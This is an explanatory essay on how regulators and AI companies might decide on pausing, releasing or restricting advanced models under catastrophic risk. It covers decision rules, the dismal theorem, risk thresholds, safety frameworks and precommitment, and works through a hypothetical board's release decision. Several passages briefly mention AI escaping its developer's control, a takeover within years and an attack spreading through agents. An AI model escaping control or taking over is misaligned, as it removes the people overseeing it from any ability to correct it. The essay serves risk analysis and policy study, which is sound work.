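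A pause is also less attractive if the world is already in danger. Earlier work on growth and extinction often assumed that an economy that stops growing is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a risky technology already exists, faster progress can lower the risk by bringing protective technology sooner and, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, by increasing spending on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

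Suppose a society has to pass through five levels of technology before it reaches a safe one, and each level carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. The total risk is 39% if it spends ten years at each level and 22% if it spends five. But moving faster does not reduce step risk, the risk from the transitions themselves, and careless haste could increase it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made their claim about speeding up technology in general, so it does not imply that speeding up AI alone lowers the risk. If AI is the most dangerous technology and other fields produce the defences, a government could reduce the total risk by slowing AI and speeding up the other fields.

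The three approaches disagree mainly because they assume different things about what happens during a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger while they wait. Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology, so they don't learn during a pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on whether people are safe in the meantime. A regulator could accept all three results and apply them to different AI systems.

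### How much a month of waiting is worth

A decision-maker can ask how much another month of waiting would reduce the risk and how much harm the delay would do. For superintelligence, both can be expressed as probabilities. The table shows roughly how much a month of waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile when the starting risk is fairly low.

| What counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Reduction in risk needed from one month |
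|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Life expectancy of people now alive, at roughly the real death rate | 0.8% | 0.06 percentage points |
| Survival of humanity, if other existential risks are 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.008 percentage points |

The required reduction is about 25 times smaller for someone who cares only about humanity's survival than for someone who uses Bostrom's basic model. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, would lower the risk from 75% to about 72%, enough to justify the pause by any of these standards. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

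The board has an easier task because its engineers can measure how often the filters fail. Suppose a month's delay causes 500 deaths, an attack would kill 10 million people, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 500. If the engineers can halve that chance every month, the first month prevents 10,000 deaths on average, the second 5,000 and the fifth 625. The sixth would prevent only about 310, fewer than the 500 caused by the delay, so the board should release the model after five months, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 16,000.

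If the engineers could lower the chance of an attack by only 2% a month, the first month of waiting would prevent 400 deaths but lead to 500 others, so waiting would not be worthwhile. That would not make the model any safer. With the chance at 1 in 500, the expected deaths from an attack would still equal the 20,000 lives that release would save, and the board would do better to look for another option, such as giving the model only to medical laboratories.

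## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities cannot be trusted

The board could work out how long to wait because it had a figure for the chance of an attack. Directors who don't trust that figure still have to decide, and they can use rules that depend on it less or not at all. These rules can lead to different choices from the same facts.

### Three rules for one decision

Suppose the board can release the model to everyone, give it only to medical laboratories, or hold it back. If a capable attacker is active, wide release leads to an attack that kills 10 million people. With laboratory access, the attacker steals some of the model's results and kills 27,000 people in a smaller attack. The table shows the net lives saved compared with holding the model back.

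| Option | No attacker | Capable attacker | Expected value if the chance of an attacker is 1 in 10,000 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 20,000 | −9,980,000 | 19,000 | 9,980,000 |
| Laboratories only | 12,000 | −15,000 | About 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

A director who maximises expected value releases the model to everyone, but only to laboratories if the chance of an attacker is above about 1 in 1,250.

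A director who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option and holds the model back, because either of the other two options could lead to deaths. This requires no probabilities, but the director would hold the model back even if the chance of an attacker were one in a trillion.

Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and the best any option could have achieved in the same circumstances. If there is no attacker, holding back has a regret of 20,000 lives, because wide release would have saved that many. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is laboratory access.

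This rule has an odd weakness, which is that removing one option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a new law forbids wide release. The most lives anyone could save falls to 12,000, and so does the greatest regret from holding back, which is now below the 15,000 for laboratory access. The director should now hold the model back, although neither remaining option has changed.

### The precautionary principle

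The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak form, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature is stronger and says people should not proceed with an activity until they fully understand its potential harms. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed.

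Under the weak form, a regulator could require better filters without proof that an attack will happen. Under the strong form, the company would have to prove that its model is safe, which its engineers cannot do.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but he argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands long trials protects patients from dangerous drugs but leaves others to die without useful ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Spending money on a precaution can also lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

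The board has the same problem, because its choice under maximin depends on which disasters its staff thought to list. Suppose the staff add a possible natural pandemic that would kill 15 million people unless laboratories had the model. Holding back then has the worst possible outcome of any option, so a director who follows maximin gives the model to the laboratories.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the benefits they would lose without it, and they tend to trust what is natural or familiar.

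In a 2006 article, he proposed narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst cases, partly because politicians tend to put off costs that bring benefits only in the distant future. Regulators would still have to consider what the precautions cost.

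### When to rule out the worst case

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense under this kind of uncertainty if two further conditions held: the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic.

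Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it would be foolish to risk death for an extra $50.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts this reasoning but doubts that many policy decisions resemble the example. Eliminating the worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He considers it a serious problem for maximin if eliminating the worst case would:

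- impose high risks and costs of its own;
- eliminate large benefits, including possible "miracles"; or
- create new risks whose probability is also unknown.

He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by ruling it out. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but that would be a mistake if society can easily bear a $10 million loss. If the possible loss were extinction, the ban would be much easier to defend.

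Despite his objections, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible case, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that policymakers never lack probabilities, because every choice is an implicit bet. AI Impacts also argues that choices are implicit bets. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices too, but that doesn't mean anyone should base policy on those probabilities.

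The two disagree more in theory than in practice, because Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give a range of probabilities. If every credible estimate of the chance of an attack is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, the board can reject wide release without choosing among them, since all are above the break-even figure of 1 in 500. If the estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the board can't decide from the range alone, because some estimates are above break-even and others are below it.

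### The dismal theorem

Even people who do use probabilities can have difficulty with fat-tailed risks, for which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) studied these risks in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is 9 feet tall, but changes in share prices have a fat one. Phillips-Robins estimates that if monthly changes in the S&P 500 index had followed a bell curve, the largest monthly gain in 150 years would have been about 16%, when it was actually 50.3%.

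Weitzman's "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that uncertainty about a distribution can make its tail fatter. Suppose future losses follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. Researchers must estimate its width from past cases, which include very few extremes, so they cannot exclude a very wide curve. If they average over all the widths that remain possible, the combined curve has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite amount of data.

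The argument also assumes that losses hurt more as people get poorer. If γ is 2, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss of welfare, so the expected loss stays finite only if each further halving is less than half as likely as the one before.

In Weitzman's model, the probabilities of larger losses don't fall fast enough to offset their severity. If the probability falls with the tenth power of the number of times consumption is halved, ten halvings are 2.6 times as likely as eleven, but 100 are only 1.1 times as likely as 101. Beyond a certain point, each halving adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

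Weitzman avoids the infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people value the survival of civilisation. The result then depends on that value, which nobody knows. If γ is 2, people who value survival at 1,000 times their present consumption should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If they value it at 100 times, they should give up 33%.

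Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and says people must judge case by case how far it applies. He lists "runaway computer systems" among the disasters it might cover, though in 2009 he considered climate change much more worrying.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem depends on special assumptions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He finds it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The assumption matters because the infinite result comes from the far end of the tail, where consumption has been halved 100 times, for example, and is far too low to keep anyone alive.

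Nordhaus also questions the fat tail, which in Weitzman's version comes from a particular statistical model and would disappear if there were a firm upper limit on the damage. To estimate how common large losses are, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He uses a typical estimate in which each further halving of output is about one-eighth as likely. The expected loss would then be infinite only if γ, which measures risk aversion, were at least 4, and he considers that higher than normal.

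This evidence is less reassuring for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, his own estimate of the tail would lower the threshold to about 3.4. That is within the range used in finance and macroeconomics studies, which *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives as 2 to 5 or even higher. Wars and depressions are also a poor guide to a catastrophe that would leave no survivors.

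Nordhaus accepts that rare events can still have a large effect on policy. He compares the problem to deciding how far from a fault line people may build. As planners consider ever rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may grow for a while and then level off, whereas under the dismal theorem it would keep growing forever. In models such as Jones's, the risk of extinction from AI resembles the case where the distance levels off, because extinction destroys a large but finite amount of welfare. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" of his approach than to its technical details.

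Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can lead to strange decisions even when the loss is finite. Phillips-Robins describes an old worry that particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The chance was extremely small, but weighing it against the value of everyone's life might have justified a ban on accelerators. He answers that the more extreme a claim is, the less people should trust the estimate behind it. He wants officials to support such a calculation with a plausible explanation of how the harm would happen, which for AI could mean describing each step of an attack.

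### Keeping options open

Option value is what people gain by being able to change their decision later. Suppose a company can offer a model through its own service, which would bring $100 million in benefits, or publish the weights, which would bring $120 million. There is a 10% chance that the model helps criminals do $1 billion of damage. If the company runs the service itself, it can withdraw the model at the first sign of misuse and limit the loss to $50 million.

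The expected value is $85 million for the service and $8 million for publishing the weights. If the service could not be withdrawn, its expected value would be −$10 million, so the ability to withdraw it is worth $95 million. That more than makes up for the service's smaller benefit.

The calculation assumes that the company gets a warning in time. If the first sign of trouble is a completed attack, the ability to withdraw the model is worth little. Weitzman saw a similar problem with climate change. People can learn as they go, but the climate responds so slowly to emissions that they may find out too late.

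Precautions can also be irreversible. Delaying advanced AI, for example, is irreversible for patients who die in the meantime. Weitzman points out that while greenhouse gases are hard to remove, money spent on unnecessary clean energy is also hard to recover.

Until 2023, White House guidance allowed agencies to postpone a decision while they gathered data, but warned that postponement has costs. Sunstein notes that an agency often can't calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

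### Several catastrophes at once

Other things besides AI could cause a catastrophe, and a government that tries to eliminate every worst case may run out of money. Martin and Pindyck show that it can be a mistake to prevent every catastrophe even when each precaution, considered alone, is worth its cost.

In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. With γ at 2, people would give up to 40% to prevent one, so both precautions appear worthwhile.

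| Choice | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one disaster. Paying for that leaves people with less, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33% to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven dangers, using rough estimates. Considered on its own, each is worth preventing because the benefit exceeds the cost. With γ at 2, however, society should prevent only five and accept the risks of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

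AI is not among the seven, but the reasoning applies to any precaution that is large compared with the economy. A worldwide halt to AI might be that large, while a few months' delay to one model would not be. AI also complicates the calculation because it could make one disaster more likely while helping to prevent another. If a halt slowed work on vaccines, a government would have to consider the halt's effects on AI risk and pandemics together.

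### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments respond to unreliable probabilities by focusing on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of restricting who can have powerful models.

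They argue that a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. A persuasive email could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the text alone may not show which. Email filters and other defences outside the model may therefore work better than restrictions on the model. They also worry that limiting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. Even if their forecast is wrong, measures such as better cybersecurity would still be useful.

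Resilience can greatly change the board's calculation. If vaccines and protective equipment cut the deaths from an attack from 10 million to 1 million, the break-even chance rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. Sunstein counts building resilience as a kind of precaution, so a government can pursue it alongside limits on AI.

Critics object that resilience works only if people survive a disaster and can learn from it. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because an error would leave no opportunity to learn. The objection also applies to a permanent loss of control over AI, after which people might be alive but unable to correct the mistake. It is weaker for most cyberattacks and biological attacks, because people could rebuild and improve their defences afterwards.

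Supporters of resilience can answer that small failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, will probably give a warning first. But that attack spread to hundreds of agents within hours, while organisations may take months to improve their security. Resilience is less reliable if damage can spread faster than people can respond.

### Conditions for letting the worst case decide

A rule that lets the worst outcome decide is easier to justify for AI when several conditions hold. Most of them are in dispute.

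| Condition | What people disagree about |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe is realistic | Many AI researchers think it is, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust their estimates |
| Nobody can estimate its probability well enough to weigh it | Sunstein thinks this may be true of AI, while Phillips-Robins thinks policymakers should still use estimates |
| It would be much worse than any harm the rule could cause | This is clear for extinction, but less clear for an attack that kills about as many people as a pandemic AI could prevent |
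| People lose little by following the rule | Amodei expects decades of medical progress within a few years, while supporters of precommitment stress that most of the benefits would only come later |
| The rule would actually prevent the catastrophe | A competitor may release a similar model anyway |
| People cannot safely learn from smaller failures first | Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to adapt, while Christiano fears a takeover within three years |

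Whether the condition about losses holds depends heavily on how much the rule forbids. If the board refuses wide release but lets laboratories use the model, it still saves 12,000 of the 20,000 lives that the model could save. A worldwide halt to AI development would give up far more, so its supporters need stronger evidence that the other conditions hold. But a halt might prevent a model from escaping its developer's control, which restricting use to laboratories would not do.

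Judging whether a catastrophe is realistic requires some estimate of its probability. Phillips-Robins notes that a 0.01% risk of an accident might be acceptable at a nuclear power plant, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be. A board that adopts a worst-case rule because it distrusts probabilities must still decide how likely a catastrophe has to be before the rule applies.

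## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Nuclear power and aviation regulators have written down how likely a fatal accident is allowed to be. Such a limit, above which an activity may not proceed, is called a risk threshold. AI companies rarely publish one. Most set limits on what their models can do without saying what chance of a catastrophe they would accept.

### The British approach

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many industries use two limits. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may refuse a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

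This duty is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent two expected deaths, a benefit of $20 million at $10 million per life. It would fail a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to pay for it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the precaution cost $2 billion, the operator could refuse.

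The right decision is harder to determine at five or ten times the benefit. Critics call ALARP vague, and some think it leads to harmful caution and holds back innovation. Written reasons make a refusal easier to check. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* says a safety justification should show how a team looked for every possible precaution and why it chose the ones it did.

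If the board followed the British approach, it could not release a model whose risk was above the upper limit, however many patients were waiting. If the risk was between the two limits, the board would have to add filters or restrict access unless the expense and lost benefits were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The lost benefits could include treatments that patients would not get because a filter also blocked legitimate research. If the risk was below the lower limit, the board could release the model without further precautions.

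### When benefits count

Regulators often say that benefits cannot justify a risk above the limit. Koessler and colleagues interpret this as a rule about applying a limit that has already been set. They think regulators should always consider benefits when setting the limit, and that larger benefits can justify a higher one. American nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

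Maritime regulators went further and calculated how much benefit society should get for each death it risks. They took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI. If AI companies capture only 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus found for innovators in general, their revenue understates the benefit by a factor of 50.

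People who favour precommitment can therefore accept a limit that takes benefits into account, as long as a company can't revisit the limit when its own model is ready. Such a limit could still block an exceptionally useful model.

Some risk standards also allow trade-offs between risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A developer might use it to argue that its model's help with vaccines outweighs its help with weapons. Faster economic growth would not count, because it is not a reduction in risk.

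### Limits in other industries

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, UK | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Aircraft, US | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
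| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Nuclear plants, Netherlands | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year |

At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure a century on average. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British transport limits are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss ones, so an AI regulator has no single industrial standard to copy. Most regulators seem to copy one another, though, and many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in 1 million a year.

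How strict a limit should be also depends on which risks it covers. American regulators used to set three separate limits for rocket launches, each 30 in 1 million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced them with a single limit of 100 in 1 million for all three combined. An AI company with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would similarly have to set each one below its limit for total risk.

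The period a limit covers also matters. A yearly limit would fit the way companies plan, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. An assessment covering only the next 12 months would miss it.

### From expected deaths to a maximum probability

A legislator can turn a tolerated number of deaths into a limit for a particular catastrophe:

maximum yearly probability = tolerated expected deaths per year ÷ deaths in the catastrophe

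Suppose the legislator tolerates 10 expected deaths a year from one company's models. An event that would kill 1 million people may then have an annual probability of at most 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so its limit is an annual probability of 1 in 800 million.

The result depends greatly on the starting point. If the legislator instead applies the common limit of 1 in 1 million to every person in the world, the legislator tolerates 8,000 deaths a year. The Dutch nuclear rule is much stricter for large accidents. It limits an accident that kills 10 × *N* people to a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ ÷ *N*², so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

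| Rule | 1 million deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 expected deaths a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 800 million a year |
| 1 in 1 million per person, worldwide | 1 in 125 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | About 1 in 6 × 10²² a year |

The middle row shows why many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. At 1 in 125 a year, a catastrophe that kills 1 million people is more likely than not within a century, even though each person's own risk is tiny. The Dutch rule is too strict to apply to extinction. Nobody could show that any technology meets a limit of 1 in 10²², and Dutch regulators did not write the rule with extinction in mind. None of the three rules counts future generations.

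The forecasts of extinction from AI look high by industrial standards. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. The specialists' figure is above the British nuclear ceiling, while the superforecasters' is in the range where operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. These forecasts cover all AI development, so one company's share would be smaller.

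A limit of 10 expected deaths a year would let the board accept a 1 in 1 million chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. Suppose the chance during the model's first year is 1 in 10,000. Release would save 20,000 patients and cause 1,000 expected deaths, so weighing benefits against risks favours release, but the limit forbids it. If the legislator had set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths because of AI's medical benefits, the model would just meet it. Much of the dispute about benefits is therefore about how many expected deaths the legislator should tolerate.

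### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

No company can show that its model has less than a 1 in 800 million chance of causing extinction. Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. Companies instead use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require more safeguards. Testers can measure whether a model guides a novice through a step in making a weapon, but they can't measure how many people will try to make one.

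The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of risk. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warn that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. They had expected the strictest duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to choose which models to examine more closely.

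They propose a way to connect capability thresholds to risk:

1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold.
2. Analysts map the steps by which a capability could lead to harm.
3. They find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. The company bases its decisions mainly on that level of capability.

In the earlier example, analysts expected ten serious attempts a year to misuse the board's model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker who got past the filters would complete a weapon. If the risk threshold is 1 in 5,000 a year, the filters can be allowed to fail in at most 2% of attempts. The company could then require any model with this capability to have filters that stop at least 98% of serious attempts, and outside testers can check whether the filters meet that requirement.

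The rule can become outdated even if the model stays the same. If the number of attempts doubles, the filters can be allowed to fail in only 1% of them. Companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause harm without estimating how likely the harm is, which can make a threshold too strict when attackers are rare or defences are good.

If capability thresholds are derived from risk estimates, a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make the estimates low. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

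Many published capability thresholds are also imprecise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which names the right danger but has no number that would allow consistent enforcement. Two companies could get the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

Other industries expect stronger evidence of safety than a test passed at the end of development. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI with aviation, where engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. Test flights without a crash would not be enough. Proposed safety arguments for AI often rely on testers finding no dangerous behaviour shortly before release, and give less attention to how developers trained the model.

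### Benefits in company policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the safety policies of 12 AI companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, and a company could follow better practices than it publishes.

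None of the 12 companies stated both how severe a harm it would tolerate and how likely it would allow that harm to be. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Without a probability, an outsider can't tell whether either company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only 1 in 1 million.

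No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past the filters. Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A rule like the board's 98% standard would need both measurable safeguard standards and tracking of outside changes.

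Companies treat benefits in different ways:

| Treatment of benefits | Example | Effect on the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | OpenAI's and xAI's definitions of the harm to prevent | The medical treatments have no official weight, though directors may still consider them privately |
| Weighed against risk | Google's 2018 AI principles; Anthropic's 2025 policy | Large enough benefits can justify a release or a looser standard |
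| Counted only below a ceiling | Meta's 2025 framework, on the most natural reading | The treatments count only if the risk is not high enough to rule out release |

Google promised in 2018 to proceed with a risky application only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this threshold very vague. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic weighed benefits and risks when it defined the deployment standards in its 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should be considered at that stage.

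Meta paired its risk assessments with benefit assessments, but also set thresholds at which it would not release a model or would stop developing it. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to the British ceiling. But Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's thresholds apply only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a very dangerous model could still pass if another model offered the same help.

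A policy that doesn't mention benefits may still allow a company to weigh them against risks. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", and a director could argue that great medical benefits justify a material risk. The public can more easily examine a comparison of benefits and risks that a company states openly than one implied by a word like "unjustifiable".

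An open comparison still requires numbers for things that are hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. They mention robust decision-making as one alternative. Planners use it for climate risks, testing each option against many possible futures. A board could use it to look for a form of release that does reasonably well whether attackers are common or rare.

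### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the total risk are acceptable.

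The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that miss a capability, improvements after testing, and attackers who get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead. It also has to report its reasons to the EU's AI Office, including the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

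The Code does not list benefits among the considerations for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its introduction does encourage precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. The board could use this passage to argue for a better filter, but not to excuse an unacceptable risk.

The Code is stricter than most company policies in two respects. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out safety margins and rarely combine separate risks into a total. The total matters because five independent risks of 1 in 10,000 add up to about 1 in 2,000.

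But the Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company writes and has to justify its own criteria, so a company could still consider benefits when deciding where the tiers begin. British nuclear regulators do not let operators choose their own upper limit on risk.

### Absolute and marginal limits

A limit can apply to the total risk or only to the risk that one model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit only the added risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase as a number of deaths or a change in probability rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

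Suppose a regulator sets an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 on the annual risk of an attack that kills 10 million people, but existing models already create a risk of 1 in 5,000. The board's model would add a risk of 1 in 1 million, or 10 expected deaths a year, and would save 20,000 patients. The limit forbids the release, although holding the model back would lower the total risk by only about 0.5%.

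A marginal limit of 1 in 100,000 per model would allow 50 models to each add that much risk. Together they would add 1 in 2,000, five times the absolute limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total rises without anyone noticing.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with competitors' models, human performance or an earlier state of the world. If the baseline also includes models that developers expect competitors to release, each developer may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Several companies' policies refer to competitors in this way.

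European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, requiring a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new train replaces an old one, but less well for AI if old models remain available, because each new model can then add to the total risk even when it is no riskier than the last.

Marginal risk is also hard to check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have. A developer who says a release adds little risk may be right, but often lacks the measurements to show it.

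A regulator could combine the two limits by setting a maximum for the whole industry and dividing it among developers. If the total were 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers shared it equally, each could add at most 1 in 100,000 a year across all its models. A developer with an unusually useful model might get a larger share, but only if others got less. One company could not set this up alone. In American aviation, the government sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators also have more legitimacy than companies to set limits for AI. Even a regulator would struggle if existing models had already used up the total, or if some developers were in countries that did not recognise the limit.

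## Committing in advance and keeping the commitment

A limit on risk protects people only if the company still obeys it when a valuable model exceeds it. Directors under pressure to release the model might do better if they had given up the choice beforehand.

### Why people tie their own hands

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even a government with good intentions can get worse results by making the best decision at each moment than by following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best option left. People foresee this and build, which they wouldn't do if the government could not change its mind.

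The board can get into the same position. Suppose its engineers can build weak filters with little effort, or strong ones if they put other projects aside. Release would again save 20,000 lives, and the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 1 in 1,000 with weak filters and 1 in 10,000 with strong ones.

| What the board does | Lives saved by treatments | Expected deaths from an attack | Net lives saved |
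|---|---|---|---|
| Release with strong filters | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Release with weak filters | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the finished model has only weak filters, directors who want to save lives will release it, because saving 10,000 lives is better than saving none. Managers who expect this have little reason to put other projects aside to work on stronger filters. If they know that the board cannot release the model without strong filters, they will try to build them, and the company could save 19,000 lives instead.

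The rule does harm if the engineers try and fail, because the board then has to hold back a model that would have saved 10,000 lives on balance. With these numbers, the rule is better if the chance of failure is below about 47%.

Real directors also care about sales, which makes the temptation stronger. The revenue from a release arrives immediately, while the evidence of danger is usually open to dispute. A director who wants to release the model can nearly always interpret the test results as permitting it.

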